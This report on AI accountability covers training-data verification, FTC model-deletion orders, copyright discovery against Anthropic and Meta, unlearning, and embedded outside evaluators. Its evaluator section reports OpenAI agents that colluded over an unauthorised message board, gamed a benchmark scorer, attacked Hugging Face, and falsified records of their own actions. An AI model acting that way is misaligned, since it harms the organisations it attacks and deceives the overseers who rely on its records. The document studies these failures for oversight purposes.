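5. The verifier retrains the suspicious segments, and some random ones, using the declared data. If the resulting weights are not close to the developer's next checkpoint, the record may be false.

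The seed prevents the developer from inventing a more acceptable training history afterwards. Changing a single character of the data would change the whole training order, and the checkpoints would no longer match it. The seed also prevents the developer from choosing starting weights that are close to those of the finished model.

The sampling in step 4 tests whether the developer used the declared data. It cannot reveal undeclared data, because the verifier has no copy to test. Retraining can reveal such data, as Choi and colleagues showed with GPT-2, a small model whose training they divided into 18 segments. When they secretly added computer code amounting to 5% of one segment's data, the sampling test did not detect it. But the weights moved further than usual, and retraining without the code gave a measurably different result.

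The less compute-intensive tests add about 1.3% to the computation used for the original training. Retraining adds further computation in proportion to the number of segments the verifier repeats, and it requires hardware that can run them.

The procedure also assumes that the developer will trust the verifier with its most valuable secrets. It requires the developer to fix the data in advance, so it cannot cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates text as it trains. An audit could therefore cover all of a chatbot's pre-training and still miss an important source of its behaviour. The verifier would also have to confirm that the company was offering the public the model it had submitted, because the two can differ, as they did when Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 to a chatbot ranking.

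Choi and colleagues do not claim that the method is secure against every deception. For example, a developer might hide undeclared data by secretly using a lower learning rate, so that the weights move less.

### How much random checks can catch

Suppose that a share *f* of the segments is false and the verifier retrains *n* of them at random. If a false segment always fails the check, the chance of catching at least one is:

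1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of segments are false, 300 checks would catch at least one about 95% of the time. The chance falls to 26% if 0.1% are false, and to 3% if 0.01% are.

This makes the method much better at finding a large undeclared dataset than a few hundred documents. In the 2025 poisoning study, the largest models' training data contained 250 planted documents, about 420,000 of its 260 billion tokens. Suppose the training was split into 10,000 segments of 26 million tokens each, and all 250 documents were in one segment and missing from the developer's declaration. Checking 300 random segments would have a 3% chance of including that one. For a 95% chance, the verifier would have to repeat 95% of the training.

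Even a check of the right segment might not reveal the documents, because they would make up only about 1.6% of its tokens, and the smallest addition that Choi and colleagues tested was 5%. If the documents were spread over 250 segments, the 300 checks would almost certainly include one of those segments, but that segment would contain only one undeclared document. Repeating a training run never gives exactly the same weights, because of small differences in how the hardware calculates, and the effect of one document would probably be too small to distinguish from this variation. Choi and colleagues accept that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors that involve only small additions.

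The same formula is useful for simpler audits. If a developer says it holds a licence for every file in an archive, a regulator can pick 300 files at random and ask for their licences. If 1% of the files in the archive had no licence, the sample would probably include at least one of them.

### Cryptographic versions

Developers would accept verification more readily if they did not have to hand over their data, and cryptography allows this in principle. The developer would commit to a dataset by publishing a code calculated from it, then produce a zero-knowledge proof showing, without revealing the data, that every training step used only that dataset. Because the proof would cover every step, unlike random checks, it would fail if training used even one undeclared document.

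In 2023, Choi and colleagues considered cryptographic proofs of training too slow to be practical. Researchers have since published zero-knowledge proofs for training neural networks, but Shen and colleagues (2026) still list these methods and ways to speed them up as directions for research.

Shen and colleagues also suggest training inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that can certify which program it is running. The developer's data could stay locked until the environment had shown that it was running the approved training code. This would take less computation than a mathematical proof, but everyone would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. They say that running modern training this way also needs more research.

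Neither method would show that the developer had described its data correctly. A proof might establish that a model was trained only on a certain dataset, even if the public summary of that dataset left out a pirate library. Hashes identify only exact copies, so an author would find no match if the copy in the dataset had a new headline or a missing comma. Someone would still have to search the data to find such omissions and altered copies.

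### What open data makes possible

With OLMo, anyone can do that search. Shi and colleagues indexed the full training data for each model they studied so they could look up any sequence of words. Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo data for documents they had expected to be new to the model, and had to replace 156 that shared long passages with that data. A direct search can quickly show whether a text was in the training data, a question membership inference often cannot settle.

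Ai2 also publishes training code and checkpoints, which is roughly the record that Choi and colleagues want developers to give a verifier. Banaei and colleagues still could not afford to repeat the main pre-training stage, which used 4 trillion tokens. Outsiders don't need permission to check a model this open, but a full check may cost more than a university can pay.

In 2025 Ai2 released OLMoTrace, a tool that searches an OLMo model's training data for passages that match the model's answer word for word. If the medical chatbot were an OLMo model, the pharmacist could select the sentence giving the wrong dose for children and might find it in an outdated reference book. The match would show that the book was in the training data and would be a good starting point for an investigation.

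Proof that a book was in the training data would not show that the book caused a model's answer. If the answer gives a dose, for example, fifty web pages might give the same dose in different words, so deleting the book might change nothing. Language models can also reproduce a passage they never saw in full by combining fragments from elsewhere. Banaei and colleagues measured how strong such indirect influence can be. After a model trained on thousands of new scientific papers, the probability it gave to each token of other, unseen papers rose by about 4% on average. Including a paper in the training data added only about another 2%.

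Training text can also cause a behavior without matching the model's output. In the subliminal learning experiments, number sequences passed on a trait they never mentioned. An outsider can use OLMoTrace to find text to suspect, but would need a training experiment like those to show that the text was the cause.

### What a regulator could use now

A regulator with the power to demand records, such as the EU's AI Office, should start by searching the training data, because this takes fewer resources and is more reliable than inferring the data's contents from the model. Other methods are useful when the data is unavailable or when the regulator doubts that its copy is complete.

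| What the regulator wants to know | Method it could use now | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a document was in the training data | Searching the developer's copy | The developer may have removed something from the copy |
| Whether the developer used a large collection | Membership inference on many documents, with comparable unused ones | The result is a reason to investigate, not proof |
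| Whether a developer will use a website's future pages | Random numbers planted in the pages | The developer may filter them out |
| Whether the declared data produced the model | Retraining random segments, as a trial | Small additions and reinforcement learning escape the check |

Regulators could already require developers to keep their data, code and checkpoints, since nobody can repeat a segment of the training without them. Requiring cryptographic proofs of a large model's whole training is not yet realistic.

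They could also require each developer to deposit a hash of its complete training data when it releases a model. The hash would not reveal the data, but if the developer later produced a copy with the pirate library removed, that copy's hash would not match the deposited one. A developer could still cheat by removing the library before calculating the hash, and only a check of the training itself could expose that.

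## Court discovery and orders to delete data or models

When someone has traced a fault to particular data, an authority can order the developer to delete the data or every model built with it. In the early 2020s, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, issued several orders requiring developers to delete models. Courts can also force a developer to hand over records of what it collected, through a process called discovery. Authors who sued Anthropic used discovery to establish that the company had downloaded millions of pirated books. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the files but not to change any model.

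### Three orders to delete models

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app. The FTC accused it of using customers' pictures to develop face-recognition software without their consent, and of keeping the pictures of people who had closed their accounts. The company neither admitted nor denied this, but accepted an order in 2021. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required the company to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" using biometric information from the app's users.

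Because the order covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the photographs, the FTC did not have to determine how much the photographs had contributed to each model, which would have been difficult. But identifying the models that had used them still required information from Everalbum's records.

The next year, the FTC reached a similar settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. The companies also paid a $1.5 million penalty. In December 2023, the FTC proposed an order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

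| Company | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to delete | How it had to show compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Building face recognition from users' photographs without consent | Photographs from closed accounts, face data used without consent, and the resulting models | Sworn statements within 30 and 90 days, and a sworn report after a year |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Collecting data from children under 13 through a weight-loss app without parental permission | The data, unless parents later agreed to its use, and any models built with it | A sworn statement about the models within 90 days |
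| Rite Aid, 2023 | Using face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters | The images and any algorithms developed with them; it also had to tell third parties to delete theirs | A yearly certificate from the chief executive |

The 90-day deadline for WW is in the order, which the law firm Wiley quotes in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Childrens Personal Information* (2022).

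Rite Aid's is the only one of the three cases in which the FTC objected to the software's performance as well as the company's handling of data. The system produced thousands of false matches, which were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid had neither tested the system's accuracy before using it nor asked its two suppliers whether they had. The remedy included a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance, so it did not depend on anyone repairing the software.

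### Checking that a model is gone

Companies usually send compliance reports to the FTC without publishing them. The World Privacy Forum asked the FTC to release Everalbum's report, and the agency agreed, except for trade secrets and other confidential business information (*FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*, 2021).

By the time it filed the report in 2022, Everalbum had renamed itself Paravision. In the published version, the company covers deletion in one sentence, stating that it had sent the FTC the required statements on time. It does not name the deleted models or explain how it identified them. Readers could not check Paravision's further statement that it had not used photographs from the app to train the technology it was then selling.

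To monitor Paravision's compliance with the order, the FTC could demand records within ten days, interview employees who agreed to talk, and send staff posing as customers. A false sworn statement would also have exposed Paravision's managers to prosecution. These safeguards are much stronger than a voluntary promise, but the published report contains no sign that anyone independent looked for remaining copies.

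### Whether the FTC still uses this remedy

The FTC has since become more reluctant to order deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that deletion was a common remedy under Lina Khan, who chaired the agency until January 2025, including in settlements with Amazon and General Motors. In March 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that deleting data and algorithms was now seen as one of "the more extreme measures", though still available. Under the current leadership, settlements with Disney and the dating site OkCupid did not require deletion.

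The FTC has also withdrawn an earlier order that barred the AI company Rytr from offering a writing tool that could produce customer reviews. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the FTC set the order aside because the complaint did not support a violation of the law and the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The case shows that an agency can withdraw a remedy when its leadership and priorities change, although this order did not require Rytr to delete data or models.

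In 2014 OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photographs to Clarifai, a face-recognition company, without telling the users. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC in April 2026 that it had deleted the photographs. It then told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them. Clarifai did not say how long those models had been in use, and nobody outside the company knows whether other models derived from them survive. Deleting the original model may achieve little when the remedy comes twelve years after the data changed hands.

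### What discovery revealed about Anthropic

Discovery is the part of a lawsuit in which each side can make the other hand over relevant evidence. In the United States this includes internal documents, written answers to questions, and sworn interviews with employees. A judge can penalise a party that refuses. Much of the evidence stays confidential, but some becomes public when the judge relies on it in a ruling.

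Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 for copying their books without permission. Ten months later, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) set out in detail how the company had acquired books:

| Source | When | Number of copies |
|---|---|---|
| Books3, a collection of pirated books | Early 2021 | 196,640 |
| Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate library | June 2021 | At least 5 million |
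| Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi), another pirate library | July 2022 | At least 2 million |
| Printed books that Anthropic bought, cut up and scanned | From 2024 | Millions |

Anthropic had not told the public that it had downloaded LibGen and PiLiMi. The evidence also included the company's reasons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written of avoiding a "legal/practice/business slog". Staff later became less keen, for legal reasons, to train on pirated books, but the company kept the files, including books it had decided not to use for training.

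Testing Claude would not have uncovered this. The authors did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy of their books, and Anthropic used software to filter Claude's answers. A public summary of training data might not have helped either, because such a summary covers the data used to train a model, and part of the fault lay in files that Anthropic had stored but not used for training. Discovery could reach those files because the authors' claim concerned the copying itself.

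The authors suing Anthropic did not get a full account of the training. Anthropic gave them a spreadsheet showing which data had gone into which models, then took it back in April 2025. The judge, William Alsup, noted that the company had resisted putting this information into the court record, and he counted the gaps in the record against it. The dispute over the spreadsheet was still unresolved when he ruled.

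He ruled that training on the authors' books was fair use, an exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, but building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. The ruling left the authors with a strong claim about the pirated files and a much weaker one about the models.

### The settlement and what it left unchanged

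The two sides agreed to settle in August 2025, before trial. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), Anthropic pays $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books before legal fees and other costs. Within 30 days of the final judgment, it must also destroy every file it downloaded from LibGen or PiLiMi and every copy made from those files. It must then certify the deletion in writing to the authors' lawyers. It may keep its scanned copies, even of the same books.

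The agreement did not require Anthropic to change any model. In it, Anthropic stated that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. This could be consistent with Alsup's finding that Anthropic had trained models on parts of both libraries, since those models may have been experimental. The spreadsheet might have shown whether they were. Neither the statement nor the duty to destroy files covers Books3.

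A new judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. One objector had asked for Anthropic's models to be deleted. In her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), she rejected this and similar requests as beyond the settlement's scope and cited Anthropic's statement about its released models. She did not describe any independent check of that statement.

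The deadline for destroying the files would have been 19 August, but the agreement makes an exception for anything Anthropic is legally required to preserve. That exception may apply because about 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have brought their own lawsuits, in which the files could be evidence. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) also lists several appeals, mostly over lawyers' fees. Since the certificate goes only to the authors' lawyers, the public may not learn when the files are gone.

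According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), authors gave up only claims about past copying in the settlement. They can still sue over Claude's answers or over anything Anthropic did after 25 August 2025. A company that knows it may face discovery again has a reason to keep its next library legal.

### Nine magazine issues

Authors who sued Meta in 2023 also learned about sources it had not disclosed. Meta had named Books3 in its paper on the first Llama model, but court filings unsealed in January 2025 showed that it had also downloaded books from LibGen to train Llama models. The judge still decided that training on the authors' books was fair use. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that 13 authors asked him for permission to appeal.

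Discovery still depends on how well a company searches its own records and how honestly it reports what it finds. In September 2026 a federal judge in California considered Meta's account of the magazines it had used for training, which identified only nine issues from a 17-year period. A single monthly magazine would have published 204 issues in that time. According to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*, the judge told Meta's lawyer that the idea that the company had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me".

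Meta's figure could be wrong even if the company didn't lie. If a developer stores scraped text without recording which publication it came from, a search for a magazine's title may miss most of its articles. But unlike someone reading a public summary of training data, the judge could question the company about an implausible answer and order it to give a better one.

### How much outsiders can rely on lawsuits

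The lawsuit against Anthropic revealed more about one developer's data than any of the European or Californian summaries. The details included dates, numbers of files, and employees' names and reasons, all backed by documents the company had to provide. Those documents included staff emails about piracy, which no disclosure law described so far would have required Anthropic to publish.

The case was also slow and expensive. Nearly two years passed between the complaint and the approval of the settlement, and by December 2025 the authors' main lawyers had spent about 22,500 hours on it. Few people could pay for that themselves. The lawyers took the risk because copyright law sets minimum damages for each work, so a successful case about hundreds of thousands of books could be worth a great deal. Lawyers would be much less interested in a fault that caused small or uncertain losses.

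Secrecy limits what people outside a lawsuit can learn. Some filings in the Anthropic case stayed sealed until January 2026, five months after the parties agreed to settle. The settlement also meant that no trial would test Anthropic's account of its training.

Only people with a legal claim can sue, and discovery normally begins only after they have given a plausible reason to think the company wronged them. An author who suspects that a developer used their novel may have no stronger evidence than a membership inference test. Even in the Anthropic case, many authors of pirated books received nothing because nobody had registered the books' copyrights in time. Martínez-Olguín ruled that people the settlement did not cover had no right to object to it.

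The parties also decide what to ask for. The parents of a child harmed by the medical chatbot's wrong dose could sue, and might obtain the developer's test results and records of earlier complaints. They might then accept compensation in a confidential settlement. The developer would have paid for the harm without having to fix the chatbot, and other parents would learn nothing from the case.

### Why removing data from a trained model is hard

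A court can order a developer to delete a file, but a trained model has no corresponding part to delete. Training on each document slightly changes a very large number of weights, and training on later documents changes the same weights again.

The most reliable remedy is to retrain without the data. For a large model, this can mean processing more than 10 trillion tokens again, then repeating the fine-tuning and safety tests. Saved checkpoints help only if the data was first used late in training. Suppose 1,000 disputed documents were scattered at random through pre-training. On average, the first would appear about 0.1% of the way through, so the developer would have to repeat almost the whole run. If the same documents were used only in the last stage of fine-tuning, the developer could restart from the checkpoint before that stage and repeat comparatively little.

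Unlearning is the cheaper alternative. In a typical method, the developer trains the model a little more to push it away from correct answers on the material it is supposed to forget, and also trains it on other material to preserve its general abilities. Even if the model then fails every question about that material, this doesn't prove that the information is gone, because the model may have learned only to stop using it.

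In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights. They used unlearning methods to make a model forget a set of facts, then retrained it on some of them and asked about the rest. They chose facts so that knowing some would not help the model work out the others. If unlearning had removed the information, the model should have kept failing on the facts it was not retaught. Instead, for knowledge from pre-training, its accuracy on those facts returned to 88% of the level before unlearning, which suggests that most of the information had stayed in the weights.

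How much this result matters depends on the purpose of the order. If the developer of the medical chatbot used unlearning to stop it giving the outdated dose, and only the developer could alter the weights, suppression might protect patients well enough. It would be riskier if hospitals could fine-tune the chatbot on their own documents, since that might bring the old dose back. Suppression would not satisfy a court order to remove everything the model gained from a stolen book.

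It is also difficult to check whether unlearning has worked. The ideal comparison is with a model trained without the disputed data, but producing one would require the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. An inspector can try to recover the information, as Deeb and Roger did, but a failed attempt may only mean that the inspector used the wrong method.

Orders like Everalbum's avoid these problems by requiring the company to delete the whole model. That is practical for a face-recognition model with one purpose. But a court would probably hesitate to order the deletion of a general-purpose model that may serve millions of people when a tiny share of its training data was wrongly obtained. An order covering every model developed "in whole or in part" with that data would be too broad, and the court would need to know much more about which data went into which model.

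### The records an order depends on

The payments in the Anthropic settlement could be precise because the pirated libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi, had catalogues listing titles, authors and ISBNs, the standard identification numbers for books. Anthropic's engineers had used these records to compare the two libraries before downloading the second, and took only the books they did not already have, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification*. The same kind of information later made it possible to match files with copyright registrations and decide whom to pay.

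It is harder to be precise about copies. *Order on Fair Use* says Anthropic made a working copy of each book it selected for training, a cleaned copy without page numbers and headers, and a third copy converted into tokens. It then copied the tokens repeatedly during training. Anthropic admitted that it would be impractical even to estimate the number of copies. Yet the settlement requires it to destroy all copies made from the pirated files and lets it keep those made from scans. Once the text has been cleaned and converted, a pirated copy and a scanned copy of the same novel may look almost identical, and distinguishing them requires a record of their origin.

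An order that reached the models as well would need further records.

| What the order has to specify | Record needed | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The files to delete | Each file's source, date and hash | The developer deletes a lawful copy and keeps the pirated one |
| The copies made from them | A log linking each cleaned or converted version to its original | The text survives in another format |
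| The models that used them | The exact version of every dataset in each training run, including runs for unreleased models | The developer overlooks a model, or deletes one that never used the data |
| Models descended from those models | A list of models fine-tuned from them or trained on their output | The data's influence continues in a newer product |
| Copies held by others | A list of customers and partners who received the data or the weights | Deletion at one company leaves the model in use elsewhere |

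The Everalbum order did not clearly establish whether a developer must also delete a student model trained on text written by a model it has to delete, as in the fourth row. The developer could argue that it never used the original photographs or books to build the student. But subliminal learning shows that a student can acquire traits from text that seems unrelated to them, so an order meant to remove the data's influence should specify whether it covers such models.

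Deletion can also destroy the evidence needed to check that it was complete. Once the pirated books are gone, nobody can use them to test whether a model learned from them or to search the company's storage for forgotten copies. A court could have an independent custodian keep one sealed set until the inspection is finished. If that is unacceptable, as it would be for images of child abuse, the developer could keep the hashes of the deleted files and of every version made from them. An inspector could then look for exact copies without seeing the contents.

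## Outside evaluators inside the companies

Authors had to sue Anthropic and wait many months to see its internal records. In 2026 AI companies began showing such records to outside evaluators much sooner and without a court order. Pressure to do this grew after July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The evaluators who investigated the break-in learned things that nobody could have discovered from outside. But OpenAI decided what they could investigate, and they could not make the company change anything.

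### The break-in at Hugging Face

An AI agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using software tools. In early July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. They were supposed to work separately, but some found a way to exchange messages. Within days, hundreds were cooperating to fool the program that scored the benchmark, and on 11 July they attacked Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

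METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from another safety organisation to OpenAI's offices for six days in late July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relies mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent each other, and on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and their chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. The investigators also talked to nine OpenAI researchers.

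They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of these had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, more than to steal the answers. Flaws in the benchmark had made many of their tasks impossible to solve as instructed, so they looked for a way to pass without solving them. They expected the scorer to check their methods as well as their answers, but OpenAI had not set up any such check.

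Hugging Face could see what happened on its own servers, but the agents' messages and reasoning were in OpenAI's records. Without those records, nobody could have counted the agents that used the board but never touched Hugging Face, or worked out what the others were looking for. Testing OpenAI's public products would not have helped much, because about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Even METR could not query that model, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

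### Checking whether the records were complete

On their first visit, the investigators received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could easily have missed agents that used the message board without taking part in the attack. After METR pointed out this limitation, OpenAI used a simple search for use of the board and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set.

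METR then checked the new set of transcripts for gaps. It picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the messages. Other auditors could use the same method wherever a developer keeps two records of the same events, since a developer that removed something from one would also have to remove it from the other to hide the removal.

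In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had also falsified part of the record of its own actions. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out better-hidden ones.

The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, with many running to millions of tokens. The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. The model made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR saw no sign that the model had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed. A model from another company might have provided a useful second opinion, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's product process its confidential records.

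### What OpenAI kept out of the investigation

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, covering events from 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and that they compromised the company's own systems after 13 July, but METR could not investigate either of these.

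One OpenAI researcher said that the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they followed each other's requests. This was the most obvious lead on the cause, but testing it would have required the training records, which the evaluators were also not allowed to see.

The Decoder reports that METR had wanted to go further, calling for investigations into whether misbehaviour could be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs and whether the developer's planned changes would deal with the causes. METR acknowledged that such investigations could take weeks or months.

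OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's public report. OpenAI allowed 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to the company had more than 100. METR says it marked every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. METR accepted no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

METR also admits to a subtler pressure on its investigators, who knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. This affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but companies have some influence over an investigation when they are free to refuse the next one.

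### How late other people found out

Hugging Face knew about the attack while it was happening. In another case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

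OpenAI has since published a list of cases in which its agents misbehaved. Fortune reported in October that the list had reached 19 cases, most of them from May or June, so the public probably learned of some of them months after they happened.

Such delays make correction harder for everyone else. An organisation that doesn't know about a breach cannot look for damage or warn the people affected, and it may delete the logs of what the agent did. A published list also contains only the cases that the developer noticed and decided to include.

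### The argument for more than black-box access

Researchers had argued for deeper access well before these incidents. In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues pointed out that an auditor with only black-box access has to guess which inputs might cause a failure. With white-box access, the auditor can calculate how to change an input to make a failure more likely, look for signs of a problem in the model's activations, or fine-tune the model to see whether a dangerous ability is merely suppressed. They also wanted auditors to see material outside the model, including the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results, so that auditors would know where to look for problems.

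Later evidence mostly supports giving auditors white-box access, although black-box auditors have found many of the faults that researchers planted in experiments. In Anthropic's hidden-objective game, the one team with black-box access was the only team to fail. Models have also become better at recognising tests, which strengthens the case. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* gives this as a reason for white-box access.

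Outside evaluators have often received a model only when it was finished and close to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo offers embedded evaluations, so it benefits if companies accept this argument. But the argument is hard to dispute in this case, because no outsider would have received the main model involved.

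Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already let METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, in a one-month exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which Casper co-wrote, recommended continuous assessments inside the companies, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear way for evaluators to escalate disagreements.

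### The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the following month that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and uses Anthropic's equipment and offices. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four organisations, each with a narrower task than METR's.

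| Evaluator and company | Subject | Duration | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and how it manages them | Ongoing | Its own reports; Anthropic cannot veto them but can require redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a separate test of its monitoring is planned | Set for each assessment | Its own findings, subject to redaction |
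| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, six staff | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December | One report, subject to redaction, with no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Continuing collaboration | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

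OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. At least for Apollo, the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) limit OpenAI's right to redact. The company cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to describe the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the deal.

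The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more serious. Transluce will study at least one such model, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, but the public will see only results for released ones. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed dangerous behaviour in a model like the one behind the July attack, it could not publish that result, though the unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI.

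METR and Transluce do not take payment from the companies for these assessments, although they accept free computing. Goodfire is less clearly an independent auditor. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

### How close this is to an employee's access

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees can point out what an evaluator has overlooked.

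The rules for conversations may discourage employees from telling Apollo about a fault they think a manager is hiding. If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

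OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Von Arx's criticism means that evaluators depend heavily on knowing what to request, but their assessments can still be useful, since reading an internal test can reveal a weakness without anyone's help. Transluce has promised to publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

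### Whether the evaluators can see the training data

OpenAI lists "training and evaluation data" among the things assessors may receive, but only as each assessment requires. Apollo will get training data relevant to its questions, along with saved versions of models and records of changes to their training. METR will be able to sample the text and actions that models produced during reinforcement learning, which are also training data.

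This is much more than any public summary provides, and it covers the stage of training that Choi and colleagues' replay method cannot check, but it is still subset access. The four organisations are mostly looking for models that deceive or escape control, and none is assigned to search the pre-training data for pirated books, illegal images or planted documents. Their evaluators would be unlikely to find the medical chatbot's outdated reference book, or even to ask about children's doses.

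Amodei's promise was broader, covering Anthropic's "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models, though it did not mention data by name. Anthropic says some information about training is too commercially sensitive or too useful to malicious people to publish, and gives this as a reason for showing it to evaluators instead.

### A conclusion without most of its evidence

In its first large study at Anthropic, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's development of new AI. This matters because models might improve faster than people can make them safe. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal figures on test scores, computing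 and staff numbers.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but most of them have to trust METR's judgement.

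The access did reveal one difference between Anthropic's public and private reports. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but still thought an overall factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

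In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. No outsider with only the public report could have raised this objection so precisely. METR could not order Anthropic to rewrite its report, but publishing the objection corrected the public's understanding of the evidence.

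### Security and independence

Companies have good reasons for limiting access. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards, and details of a training method could be very valuable to a competitor. Every outside organisation that holds such material is another place to steal it from. METR (2026) disclosed that it had two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them access to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

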